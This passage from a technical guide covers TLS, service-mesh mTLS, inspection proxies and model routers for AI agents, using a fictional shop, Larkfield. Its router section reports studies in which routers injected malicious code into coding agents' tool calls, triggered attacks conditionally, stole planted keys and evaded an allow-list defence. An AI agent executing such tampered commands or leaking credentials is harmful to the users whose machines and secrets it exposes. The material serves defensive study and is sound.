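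The shared proxy is outside the agent's pod, so it is harder to tamper with. Still, Ambient Mesh's *Controlling mesh egress* warns that a workload could stay out of the mesh and so avoid its outbound rules. Both designs also need a NetworkPolicy.

### Accepting or refusing plain text

Installing a mesh doesn't by itself stop plain HTTP. Istio's *PeerAuthentication* defines the modes that decide what a service accepts:

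- `PERMISSIVE` accepts both mTLS and plain text. It is the default.
- `STRICT` accepts only mTLS.
- `DISABLE` turns mTLS off for a service that uses a sidecar. Ambient mode doesn't support it.
- `UNSET` takes the mode of the namespace or the whole mesh, and means `PERMISSIVE` if neither sets one.

Permissive mode lets a team move its services into the mesh one at a time. While it is on, an attacker in an unrelated pod can send plain HTTP to the orders server. Istio's *Mutual TLS Migration* notes that such traffic gets no authentication or authorization checks by default. An explicit rule that requires a particular caller will still block it, because a plain-text connection carries no identity for the rule to match. To close this gap, teams usually log plain-text connections, move the remaining callers into the mesh, and then switch to `STRICT`.

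Even `STRICT` applies only to incoming connections. If someone accidentally removed the agent's pod from the mesh, the agent would try to send its access token in plain text. The real orders server would refuse the connection, but an attacker on the path could accept it. An outbound NetworkPolicy can prevent this by allowing the agent's pods to reach internal services only on port 15008, which the encrypted tunnels use.

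Any workload with a valid certificate can call a service in `STRICT` mode until the operator adds an authorization policy listing the callers the service accepts. Istio recommends denying everything and then allowing specific callers. If the operator forgets a legitimate caller, somebody notices when that caller gets an error, but a forgotten restriction in a policy that allows everything else can go unnoticed for years.

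### How workloads get SPIFFE identities

The names in these certificates follow a standard called SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). A SPIFFE ID looks like a web address. For example, `spiffe://cluster.local/ns/support/sa/support-agent` identifies the service account `support-agent` in the namespace `support`. The CA vouches for this ID instead of the host name it would vouch for in an ordinary certificate.

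The CA must have some way to know which program is asking. Istio's own CA relies on tokens that Kubernetes issues to pods. SPIRE, a separate implementation of the standard, works across other platforms too. It has a central server and a small helper program on each node, which its documentation calls an agent although it has nothing to do with AI. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process, which in outline is:

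1. The operator registers each workload with the server. An entry might give the ID above to any process in the `support` namespace that runs under the `support-agent` account.
2. The helper proves which node it is on. On a cloud machine it can show an identity document from the cloud provider, which the server checks with the provider.
3. The server tells the helper which workloads may run on its node and signs certificates for them. The helper keeps these ready.
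4. A workload asks the helper for its certificate through a local socket. It sends no password.
5. The helper gets the caller's process ID from the operating system's kernel, looks up the process's namespace and account, and compares them with the registered entries. If one matches, it hands over the certificate.

Step 5 gives a program its first secret without anyone having to put a secret in its container beforehand. The identity belongs to anything that matches the entry, so if an agent writes a script and runs it in its own container, the script can usually get the same certificate.

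SPIRE's certificates last one hour by default, according to the *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts both projects. A thief can't use a stolen key after its certificate expires, so quick revocation matters less. The helper sends each new certificate and any change to the list of trusted CAs to the workload over a connection that stays open. The workload has to start using the new certificate without a restart, because a program that reads its certificate file only at startup will fail after an hour.

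### Kagenti, a mesh built for agents

Kagenti, a Red Hat project for running AI agents on Kubernetes, uses SPIRE and Istio's ambient mode. Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026) describes a two-week trial from January 2026 in which Roy Belio deployed coordinator, worker and critic agents.

Kagenti added two helper containers to each agent's pod without any configuration. One, `spiffe-helper`, fetched the agent's certificate from SPIRE and kept it up to date. The other registered the agent with Keycloak, a login server, so the agent could get short-lived access tokens. The ztunnel on each node handled mTLS between pods.

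Belio set the agents' namespace to `STRICT` and wrote two authorization policies, one admitting Kagenti's system services and the other admitting any pod in the same namespace. He then ran `curl` from a pod in a different namespace. The ztunnel reset the connection before any HTTP exchange, so `curl` reported a status of 000 rather than the 403 that a web server's refusal would have produced.

This confirms that the policies kept out one unauthorized caller, but it doesn't show which rule did so. If the test pod was outside the mesh, `STRICT` alone would have rejected it, and a mistake in the authorization policies might have gone unnoticed. The authorization policies also let any pod in the namespace call any agent, so a compromised worker could have given orders to the coordinator. Naming individual service accounts would prevent that.

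Belio wrote a rule to restrict callers to certain HTTP methods, but the ztunnel did not apply it, because a ztunnel handles connections and doesn't parse the HTTP inside them. Rules about methods, paths or headers need an additional component, a waypoint proxy.

The agents used `http://` addresses to reach each other, as is normal inside a mesh. A toolkit that refuses plain HTTP would reject these addresses, even though the mesh encrypts the traffic. The agents also sent traces (records of what they received, called and returned) to a collector at an `http://` address. Traces can contain the same private data as prompts, so this connection belongs in the inventory. When Belio had the wrong port for the collector, the traces disappeared without an error message. A new outbound rule could also block the traces, and the team would lose its audit trail without knowing.

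Kagenti was alpha software at the time, and Red Hat doesn't sell it as a supported product. A later version replaces some of the parts Belio used. His account is more useful as a worked example of the design than as evidence of how reliable it is.

### Securing inbound endpoints

All five connections in Larkfield's inventory are outbound, but the agent also receives customers' messages through the shop's website. Traffic from the internet enters a cluster through an ingress, a proxy that usually terminates TLS. The ingress should require at least TLS 1.2, which is configured in Istio with the gateway's `minProtocolVersion` setting. The traffic needs encryption again between the ingress and the agent's pod, and mTLS in the mesh can provide it.

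A website usually redirects requests on port 80 to `https`. For an endpoint used by programs, such as an MCP or A2A server, closing port 80 is safer, because a client with an `http` address then fails at once instead of sending its token unencrypted before each redirect.

The operator should also limit who can change the ingress. Istio advises that only trusted administrators create gateways and that each gateway list specific host names. If a gateway uses a wildcard host, anyone who can create routes in the cluster could expose an internal service publicly by mistake.

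A tool server that only the local agent uses should listen on `127.0.0.1`, which limits it to connections from its own pod, rather than `0.0.0.0`, which admits other pods. KodeKloud's *Kubernetes Networking Deep Dive* notes that a NetworkPolicy can't restrict local traffic, so every container in the pod can still reach the server, including any that run code the agent has written. On Linux, `ss -tlnp` shows which address each server is listening on.

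### Automating renewal

The lifetimes of public certificates are getting shorter, so an ingress needs to renew them automatically. Most public CAs support ACME, a protocol that lets a program prove control of a domain and obtain a new certificate.

An ACME client that runs on a fixed schedule can still let certificates expire. The free CA Let's Encrypt will shorten its default certificates from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027 and to 45 on 16 February 2028, and webhosting.today's *Let's Encrypt Changes Its Root Certificates on May 13* (2026) warns that scripts with fixed dates will need correcting. A script that renews every 60 days now has 30 days to spare. That margin will fall to four days in 2027, and from 2028 the certificate will expire 15 days before each renewal. A client that calculates the renewal date from the certificate's expiry date avoids this problem. Operators can test the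 change early with Let's Encrypt's optional `tlsserver` profile, which has issued 45-day certificates since May 2026.

The choice of CA will soon matter less for automation. From 15 March 2027, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires every CA that Chrome trusts to offer automated issuance and renewal for each type of server certificate it issues.

Rules that block outbound traffic can break certificate renewal, because the renewal program has to reach the CA. If the operator forgets to allow that connection, the problem stays hidden until the current certificate expires weeks later. A server may also keep using the old certificate after the new file arrives. Alerts should therefore be based on the expiry date of the certificate the server presents to clients, not the one in the file.

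### Public certificates for clients

Public CAs have largely stopped issuing certificates for client authentication, and the remaining exceptions end in March 2027. A certificate's extended key usage field lists what its holder may use it for. Until recently, many public certificates listed both server and client authentication, so a company could use its website's certificate to identify itself as a client in mTLS.

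Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025) set out a gradual withdrawal of certificates that support client authentication, and the last customers who could still get them lost the option on 8 July 2026. DigiCert stopped including client authentication by default in October 2025, but customers can still request it until 1 March 2027, according to DigiCert's *Removing the client authentication EKU from public TLS certificates*. Both CAs are responding to Chrome's requirement that the CAs it trusts issue certificates for servers only. The requirement applies to all certificates issued from 15 March 2027. The original deadline was June 2026, which explains Let's Encrypt's earlier date.

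Certificates that already include client authentication remain valid until they expire, so connections fail only after renewal. The new certificate installs correctly and the website works, but a partner's server rejects the certificate when the company connects as a client. Anyone who uses a public certificate for mTLS should check its extended key usage field now with `openssl x509 -in client.pem -noout -ext extendedKeyUsage`.

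Meshes aren't affected, because they use their own CA and Chrome's policy doesn't cover private CAs. A private CA is also a better choice for most other uses, as Let's Encrypt suggests. A public certificate shows only that its holder controls a domain name, which anyone can register. A server that accepts client certificates from public CAs therefore has to check the name in each one, or it will admit anyone with a domain.

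If Larkfield's supplier wants mTLS on connection 5, the supplier can issue Larkfield a client certificate from its own private CA. DigiCert recommends its X9 service, a set of CAs outside the browsers' control, for connections between companies. X9 could suit a bank with hundreds of partners, but it seems excessive for a shop with one partner.

### What the network can't judge

The mesh can verify that the support agent is calling the orders server, but not whether the agent should be issuing a particular refund. If a false tool result leads the model to refund order 4417, the request still arrives over mTLS with the right certificate and passes every policy described so far.

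Finer HTTP rules, based on methods and paths, can't distinguish one MCP tool from another. On an ordinary web API, a waypoint proxy could allow `GET /orders` and block `POST /refunds`. But an MCP client sends every message as a POST to the same address, with the tool's name in the body, so calls to `lookup_order` and `issue_refund` match the same rule. Either the orders server has to enforce the refund limit itself, or Larkfield has to use a proxy that can parse MCP messages.

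Processes in the same pod also share an identity. The Node.js subprocess on connection 4 runs in the agent's pod, so it can call the orders server as the agent, although it only needs to check addresses. Moving the subprocess to its own pod with its own service account would give it a separate identity, but the agent would then have to reach it over the network.

The mesh's encryption stops at the egress gateway. From there to the model provider, only the agent's own TLS connection protects the prompt and the API key, and the strength of that connection depends on the client that opened it. The agent still needs its API key because the provider won't accept a SPIFFE certificate from Larkfield's private CA.

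### Larkfield's configuration

The configuration below encrypts connection 3 without changing the orders server. The agent runs in the `support` namespace, the orders server in `orders` and an egress gateway in `egress`. All three namespaces need the label that adds them to the mesh, though the sketch shows it only for `orders`.

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Namespace
metadata:
  name: orders
  labels:
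    istio.io/dataplane-mode: ambient
---
# Refuse plain text
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
kind: PeerAuthentication
metadata:
  name: require-mtls
  namespace: orders
spec:
  mtls:
    mode: STRICT
---
# Accept calls only from the support agent
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
kind: AuthorizationPolicy
metadata:
  name: support-agent-only
  namespace: orders
spec:
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      app: orders-mcp
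  action: ALLOW
  rules:
  - from:
    - source:
        principals: ["cluster.local/ns/support/sa/support-agent"]
---
# Limit what the agent's pods can reach
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-egress
  namespace: support
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: support-agent
  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
  egress:
  - to:                        # the cluster's DNS server
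    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          k8s-app: kube-dns
    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
  - to:                        # encrypted tunnels only
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchExpressions:
        - key: kubernetes.io/metadata.name
          operator: In
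          values: ["orders", "egress"]
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 15008}
```

Larkfield should first put the namespaces in the mesh, then check that the agent's calls use mTLS, and only then turn on `STRICT` and the two restrictions. If it also limits the orders server's inbound traffic with a NetworkPolicy, that policy has to allow port 15008 and the address `169.254.7.127`. Istio's *Ambient and Kubernetes NetworkPolicy* explains that Kubernetes' health checks appear to come from this address in ambient mode. If the policy blocks them, Kubernetes may treat a healthy server as failed and restart it.

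Connections 1, 2, 4 and 5 leave through the gateway. Larkfield registers the four host names with the mesh, plus the courier's authorization server if it has a different name, and adds a NetworkPolicy that lets only the gateway reach the internet, on port 443. The gateway can pass the TLS connections through without decrypting them. A team whose cluster used the same design published its configuration in an article for Istio, but as printed, one rule would probably block the pods from their own gateway, because it allows port 15008 only to the `istio-system` namespace and the gateway runs in `production`.

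The toolkit will still refuse `http://orders.internal:8080`, because it can't detect that the mesh encrypts the connection. Larkfield can record a temporary exception for this address with much less risk than before, but it should still give the orders server a certificate and move to `https`. The agent would then check the server's identity itself, and a mistake in the mesh's configuration wouldn't expose the token.

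## Handling proxies and gateways that decrypt agent traffic

Larkfield's egress gateway knows which host each connection goes to but can't read what is inside. Many organisations go further and decrypt the traffic, because some jobs need the plain text:

- logging prompts, replies and tool calls, so that someone can later reconstruct what an agent did
- searching outgoing requests for data that shouldn't leave the organisation, such as card numbers or customer lists
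- adding credentials that the agent never sees
- allowing or blocking individual requests

Unlike the service mesh, a proxy that reads the body of an MCP message can distinguish `lookup_order` from `issue_refund`, and it could block any refund above £50. Capsem's *MITM Proxy* describes this kind of request filtering in a sandbox for agents. The proxy decrypts each request, checks it with a policy engine, then blocks or forwards it and records the result.

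In return, the organisation gets a machine that can read and change everything its agents send and receive. The proxy's logs also need protection.

### Keeping credentials out of the agent

If Larkfield doesn't want its agent to hold the model provider's API key, it can give the agent a token that works only at the proxy. The proxy checks the token, removes it, adds the real key and forwards the request. An attacker who tricks the agent into printing its environment variables gets a token that is useless outside Larkfield's network. The attacker can still send requests through the proxy while controlling the agent, so the proxy should also limit spending.

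The real keys are now in one place, and the proxy must send each key only to the service it belongs to. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway that gives access to many models through one address, had a flaw (CVE-2026-84377) that let keys go elsewhere. The blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) explains that any logged-in user could add a parameter that changed a request's destination, and LiteLLM would send its own provider keys there. LiteLLM checked for dangerous parameters, but its list of forbidden ones was incomplete and the check ignored parameters nested inside other fields. It is safer to store a fixed destination with each key and ignore any address in the request.

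### Interception step by step

When the agent calls `api.model.example` through an intercepting proxy, the following happens:

1. The agent asks the proxy for a tunnel to `api.model.example` on port 443. Some networks redirect traffic to the proxy without any setting in the agent, in which case the proxy reads the name from the ClientHello.
2. The proxy opens its own TLS connection to the real service and validates the certificate.
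3. The proxy creates a new certificate for `api.model.example` and signs it with the inspection CA, which is the organisation's own authority for this purpose.
4. The agent validates the new certificate. The name and dates are correct, and the chain ends at the inspection CA, which is in the agent's trust store, so the handshake succeeds.
5. The agent sends its request. The proxy decrypts it, does its logging and checks, and encrypts it again for the connection to the real service.
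6. The reply returns the same way, and the proxy can read or change it too.

The order varies, and some proxies contact the real service only after they have read the request.

The agent never receives the real service's certificate, so it can't tell whether that certificate has expired, names a different host or comes from an unknown CA. The strict settings in Larkfield's toolkit apply only to the connection between the agent and the proxy. The proxy therefore needs the same settings for its outgoing connections, and it must refuse the request if validation fails. Otherwise, the agent would receive a valid certificate from the proxy even if the server behind it belonged to an attacker.

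### The Coder flaw

Coder makes software that organisations use to set up remote development environments. One component, AI Bridge, passes developers' model requests to the providers and handles authentication, auditing and routing. Some AI tools can't change the address they use for the model, so Coder added an intercepting proxy for them. Coder's *AI Bridge Proxy* explains that it decrypts traffic to the AI providers it supports and tunnels everything else untouched. A model request passes through three connections:

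1. from the AI tool to AI Bridge Proxy
2. from AI Bridge Proxy to the Coder server, where AI Bridge runs
3. from AI Bridge to the model provider

In July 2026 Coder disclosed that, by default, its AI Bridge Proxy didn't check certificates on the connection to the Coder server. Its advisory, listed in OSV as *Coder's AI Bridge Proxy skips TLS certificate verification in default configuration* (2026), traces the fault to the default connection settings of the proxy's server, which included `InsecureSkipVerify: true`. Coder's code replaced these with safe settings only if an administrator had configured an upstream proxy, meaning a second proxy for outgoing traffic.

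An attacker between the proxy and the Coder server could therefore present a certificate they had made themselves and collect Coder session tokens, any API keys developers had supplied, and full prompts and replies. The advisory says an attacker could get into that position by redirecting traffic on the local network, tampering with DNS, or changing the proxy's environment variables. The last method works because the unsafe settings also used `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`.

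Every tool whose model traffic went through the proxy was exposed, however carefully it validated certificates. The tool's connection ended at AI Bridge Proxy, which presented a valid certificate from the inspection CA. A higher minimum TLS version or a pin on the inspection CA would not have helped, and the tool's logs would have shown nothing unusual.

| Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|
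| 2.30.0 to 2.32.6 | 2.32.7 |
| 2.33.0 to 2.33.7 | 2.33.8 |
| 2.34.0 and 2.34.1 | 2.34.2 |

NVD's *CVE-2026-55436 Detail* gives the same cause and versions. Release lines before 2.30 are unaffected because they don't include the proxy. The advisory rates the severity at 7.4 out of 10, with high attack complexity. It credits Anthropic's security team with reporting the flaw and mentions no real attacks. The number of exposed organisations was probably modest, because the proxy is a paid feature that administrators have to turn on. "Default configuration" means the proxy's initial settings after an administrator turned it on.

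The fix makes the proxy validate certificates against the system's trust store in every configuration and require TLS 1.2 or later. If a private CA issued the Coder server's certificate, the administrator should add that CA to the trust store before upgrading. Otherwise, the proxy will probably reject the server's certificate.

Coder says installations are effectively unaffected if the two components communicate over loopback, meaning within one machine. The proxy runs inside the Coder server's process, but it connects to the server's access URL, the same address that users connect to. If that URL leads to a load balancer, the traffic may leave the machine before coming back, so an installation may be affected even though the proxy and server share a process.

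Even fixed versions can expose the session token in another way. Coder's *Setup* warns that, by default, AI tools send this token to the proxy over plain HTTP when they request the tunnel in step 1 of interception. Coder recommends giving the proxy its own certificate so that this request also uses TLS.

### When an explicit gateway is simpler

Interception is unnecessary if the agent can use a different model address. Larkfield could run a gateway at `https://models.internal` and set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` or its equivalent to that address. The gateway would present an ordinary certificate for its own name, then validate the provider's certificate on a second connection. It could log requests and add the API key as an intercepting proxy does.

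This design needs no certificate authority that can impersonate other sites. A reviewer can also see from the address in the configuration which machine decrypts the traffic. Coder likewise lets tools that support a custom address connect directly to AI Bridge. An intercepting proxy is more useful for tools with fixed addresses, or when an organisation wants to inspect all web traffic from an agent's scripts.

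### Making an agent accept the inspection CA

The first sign of an intercepting proxy is often a login that only partly succeeds. According to *Codex CLI Behind TLS-Inspecting Proxies* (2026), a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can complete the login page in a browser, but Codex then fails with a certificate error when it requests its access token. The browser uses the operating system's trust store, where the administrator has installed the inspection CA, but the command-line program may use a different one. Craft, which makes another agent program, reports the same symptom. Pages load in the program's built-in browser, but the agent's own requests fail.

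The fix is to add the inspection CA to the list that each program actually reads. Coding agents differ in where they look:

| Program | Where it finds extra CAs |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Operating system's trust store, and the file in `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` |
| Codex | File in `CODEX_CA_CERTIFICATE`, or in `SSL_CERT_FILE` if the first variable is unset |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | File in `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` |
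| Python programs that use requests | File in `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` |
| curl | File in `CURL_CA_BUNDLE` or `SSL_CERT_FILE` |

The Codex row comes from OpenAI's *Environment variables*, and the last three rows come from Coder's guides. Anthropic says Claude Code trusts both its built-in CA list and the operating system's store, so an inspection CA in the system store normally works without further settings. But a copy installed through npm on Node.js older than 22.15 can't read the system store and needs `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS`. An administrator can also set `CLAUDE_CODE_CERT_STORE` to `bundled` or `system` to limit Claude Code to one of the two lists.

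A variable set in a terminal may not reach every Claude Code session. Background agents run under a shared supervisor process, which inherits its environment from whichever terminal started it, so a developer's agents may work one day and fail the next with no change in configuration. Anthropic advises putting the variables in `~/.claude/settings.json` or in centrally managed settings. The debug log shows whether the certificate file loaded. The `/status` screen shows the path in `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` even if Claude Code couldn't read the file.

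If Larkfield intercepted connection 4, it would also have to pass `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` to the Node.js subprocess, which doesn't inherit it.

Some variables, such as `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS`, add to the usual CAs, while others, such as `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE`, replace them. Coder suggests setting four variables to the same certificate file, and its example file contains only the proxy's CA. With that file, a Python program that uses requests could reach the AI providers but would reject the genuine certificates of all sites that the proxy tunnels without decrypting. If a variable replaces the usual CAs, its file should contain the public CAs as well as the proxy's. Anthropic's instructions for another product, Claude Science, call for two differently built files on inspected networks, one for the app and one for package downloads.

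For its own Python agent, Larkfield can add the inspection CA to one connection's settings:

```python
ctx = ssl.create_default_context()
ctx.load_verify_locations("/etc/larkfield/inspection-ca.pem")
```

The first line loads the usual CAs and the second adds the inspection CA. Coder also prefers configuring the individual tool to adding the CA to the system trust store, which would make every program on the machine accept the proxy's certificates.

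Turning off certificate validation instead would make the agent accept the company's proxy, but also anyone who intercepts traffic between the agent and the proxy. The risk is greater when someone takes a laptop with `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0` to a café, where traffic may not go through the company's proxy at all and any attacker on the Wi-Fi can impersonate the model provider.

A successful connection doesn't prove the setup is correct. Cato Networks' *Fixing TLS Inspection Issues for Claude Code* tells users of its inspection service to retry the failed operation with inspection still on. A client that doesn't validate certificates would also pass this test, so someone also has to check for settings that disable validation.

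#### Guarding the inspection CA

Anyone who steals the inspection CA's private key can impersonate almost any site to every program that trusts the CA. Coder recommends giving only the proxy's process access to the key file and using a secrets manager where possible. Its sample command creates a CA that is valid for ten years, so a thief could use the key for years unless someone removes the CA from every client.

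An organisation can create a separate inspection CA or have its existing company CA issue an intermediate certificate for the proxy. The second option saves work because the machines already trust the company CA. However, someone who stole the proxy's key could then impersonate servers to all of those machines, including ones whose traffic nobody needs to inspect.

Larkfield has a particular reason to keep its inspection CA separate from its internal CA. Its agent identifies the orders server on connection 3 by trusting only the internal CA. If that CA also issued the proxy's intermediate certificate, the agent would accept a certificate for `orders.internal` from the proxy or from anyone who had stolen the proxy's key.

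### Why pinned clients fail

A pinned client looks for a known public key in the certificate chain it has validated. Behind an intercepting proxy, that chain contains the proxy's certificate and the inspection CA, and neither has the provider's key. The client closes the connection because it can't distinguish an employer's proxy from an attacker's. Adding the inspection CA to the trust store doesn't help, since the pin is a second check after normal validation.

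The organisation can **exempt the destination**, so the proxy tunnels the connection without decrypting it. The client then receives the real certificate, and its pin works again. The proxy can still record the host name and the amount of data, but logging and data-loss checks on the content have to move into the toolkit. This is the best choice for a connection that has to be private from the proxy's operators.

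An organisation can also **pin at the proxy**. The agent trusts the inspection CA, and the proxy checks the provider's key on its own connection to the provider. When a key changes, only the proxy needs new pins, instead of every agent. But a mistake in the pins will cut off all the agents at once, and the proxy's software has to support pinning, so this suits organisations with a real requirement to pin.

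For most outside services, the organisation should remove the pin. The proxy's normal certificate validation gives enough protection, and pinning a public provider's certificate is likely to cause outages even without a proxy.

Mutual TLS has a similar problem. The proxy doesn't have the agent's private key, so it can't present the agent's certificate on the second connection. If Larkfield and its supplier adopted mutual TLS on connection 5, Larkfield would have to exempt that connection or give the proxy its own client certificate. In the second case, the supplier would see the proxy's identity and couldn't tell which of Larkfield's programs had called.

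### Third-party gateways and routers

Developers use model resellers, often called routers, to get lower prices, switch automatically when a provider fails, or reach models that aren't sold in their country. A router doesn't need an inspection CA because the agent connects to the router's own hostname. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router decrypts the request, attaches its own provider key and opens a second connection. Certificate pinning only confirms that the agent has reached the intended router.

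Router operators can also buy access from other routers. A developer might pay a reseller that gets its access from a wholesaler, which uses a large routing service. Each of them can read and change the traffic, but the developer's configuration shows only the reseller.

#### How many routers are malicious

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers. They bought access to 28 from online marketplaces and storefronts and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to the summary of their method in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they opened an account with each router, connected a sandboxed coding agent, and gave it tasks that involved shell commands, package installation and file changes. They ran every tool call the routers returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They also exposed planted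 credentials to the routers, including Amazon cloud keys and a cryptocurrency wallet key, and monitored whether anyone used them.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code in tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the attack until a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The nine routers that altered tool calls are about 2% of the total. One began altering them only after it had handled 50 requests, so a short trial would have missed it. Another attacked only Rust or Go projects, and only when the agent was running without asking its user for approval.

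The sample may contain more malicious routers than the tests found. Some routers may have had triggers that the tests didn't set off, and the tests would have missed any router that stored credentials without using them. But the sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and left out enterprise services, so the 2% figure is weak evidence about a large commercial gateway with a contract and a known owner. One malicious router among 28 is also too little evidence to show whether paying for access makes it safer.

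An honest router can also expose its users. Liu and colleagues set up badly secured relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon passed through them. The relays could read this traffic, and the users may not have known the relays existed. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval, so an altered command would have run on the user's machine.

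Even a router that doesn't attack its customers can cheat them by supplying a cheaper model than the one they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers and tested 24 model endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a test that tries to recognise a model from its answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers, a gap that would matter to anyone relying on the answers, whatever its cause. The recognition test is probabilistic and the three resellers were chosen partly for their popularity, so the results don't show how common substitution is across the whole market.

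#### What the agent can do about it

Coding agents have little defence of their own against a router that tampers with their traffic. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) put such a router in front of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Without added protection, none of the four stopped any of the attacks.

Liu and colleagues tested two protections that a toolkit could add. The first blocks shell commands that download from unapproved domains or install unapproved packages. It stopped every altered command in a synthetic test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. But it stopped none when the attacker knew about the rule and hosted the malicious code on an approved domain. The second protection scores each tool call for suspicious features. It caught 89% of simple attacks but only half of those that swapped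 in a package with a misspelt name, and it flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. The approval list is still worth having, but neither protection helps against a router that only copies secrets.

Another check, used in *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), is to send identical requests to the router and the official service and compare the input token counts they report. A higher count from the router may mean that it added instructions to the prompt or inflated the bill. Because this check uses single requests, it can miss changes that appear only in long conversations or when the agent runs tools.

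A stronger solution would let the agent confirm that a tool call came from the model. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their responses, including the tool's name and arguments, so that the signature would fail if a router changed them. As of April 2026, they knew of no major provider that did this. A signature wouldn't stop a router from reading the request.

Xie and colleagues take another approach that needs no help from the provider. Their router handles plain text only inside an enclave, a part of the processor that the machine's operator can't read or change. Before sending anything, a small program beside the agent verifies which code is running in the enclave and pins the enclave's certificate. The prototype blocked all four kinds of attack from Liu and colleagues' study and added about six milliseconds to each request. The operator can still see the size and timing of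 requests, and the design assumes the processor's protection holds. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) extends the idea to gateways that choose between providers, with a signed record of the route each request took.

These are research designs, so for now the choice of operator matters most. Larkfield uses one model provider and doesn't need a router, so it should connect directly. A team that needs several providers can run its own gateway, which removes the unknown operator but leaves the risk of flaws in the software. Fu and colleagues note that in March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that stole credentials from machines that installed them. The team should therefore pin the gateway software to a reviewed version and use the egress rules to let it reach only the model providers.

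## Assigning each control to the toolkit or the deployment

In the Coder flaw, AI tools validated the proxy's certificate, but the proxy didn't validate the certificate on the next connection. Controls are often missing at a boundary like this, where the team on each side can reasonably assume that the other has handled them.

Protocol specifications and public guidance assign only a few of the responsibilities for transport security. The people who build an agent and the people who run it have to agree on the rest.

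### What MCP and A2A require

A specification uses "must" for rules that every conforming implementation has to follow and "should" for rules that an implementation may break for a good reason.

MCP's firmest transport rules are in its authorization chapter. The November 2025 version requires authorization servers to use HTTPS and implementations to follow OAuth 2.1's rules for protecting tokens in transit, which in practice means the tool server must use HTTPS too. But authorization is optional in MCP, as Speakeasy, a vendor of MCP software, points out, so the rules cover Larkfield's courier, which uses OAuth, but not its orders server, which accepts a fixed token over plain HTTP.

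For local servers, MCP has only a recommendation ("should") that they listen on `127.0.0.1`. A stdio server takes its credentials from its environment instead of using the OAuth process.

A2A is stricter about encryption. Version 0.3, from July 2025, requires HTTPS in production but only recommends modern TLS settings and validation of the server's certificate. A client could therefore meet every requirement and still have an encrypted connection to an attacker. Because the HTTPS requirement covers only production, it also allows plain HTTP in testing, and test settings sometimes end up in production. Both specifications change often, so a reviewer should check which version each partner has implemented.

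Neither specification assigns these rules to a particular team. The "client" that should validate a certificate could be the SDK, the application built on it or a proxy in between. The specifications also leave open who supplies the list of trusted CAs, who notices when a certificate is about to expire, and who stops a program that ignores the protocol.

### What the NSA and OWASP add

In 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation Leveraging Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Microsoft's *NSA MCP Alignment*, dated 22 May 2026, identifies eleven themes in it, including authentication, least-privilege access to tools, replay protection, and unapproved servers. Encryption in transit isn't a separate theme. Microsoft warns that it hasn't compared its toolkit with the NSA document section by section, so the list doesn't show how much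 the NSA wrote about TLS.

Themes like these describe a whole system, so an organisation could agree with all eleven without deciding who should carry out any of them. For example, either a toolkit or a gateway could provide "zero-trust defaults".

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, lists insecure communication between agents as its seventh risk. Microsoft's *OWASP COMPLIANCE*, last updated in March 2026, summarises the risk as agents collaborating without adequate authentication, confidentiality or validation. Mutual TLS can provide authentication and confidentiality on a single connection, and a deployment can add it through a service mesh. Validation here also includes checking the content of messages, which a mesh can't do, so reducing this risk takes work from both the toolkit and the deployment.

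### What Microsoft's toolkit checks

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, announced on 2 April in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), is open-source software that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. It is a good test of where responsibility lies because some of its documents describe transport security as covered, while others leave the network to somebody else.

The component that deals with TLS is called `McpAuthPolicy`. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification dated 28 July 2025, sets out its check in six steps:

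1. Refuse an unknown authentication method. The recognised ones are OAuth, mTLS, bearer token, API key and none.
2. Refuse "none", unless the operator has changed the default.
3. If the policy has an entry for this server, compare the method with the ones listed there.
4. If the server requires TLS and its URL starts with `http://`, refuse.
5. If the URL uses TLS, verify that the connection meets the minimum version, which is 1.2 by default.
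6. If the policy has no entry for this server, compare the method with a default list.

The `McpAuthPolicy` check receives only the server's name, the name of the authentication method and the URL, all as text. It doesn't receive a certificate or an open connection, so, as specified, it checks the address and leaves certificate validation to whichever HTTP client makes the request. The "mtls" value is also only a label, and the check doesn't confirm that the agent presents a client certificate.

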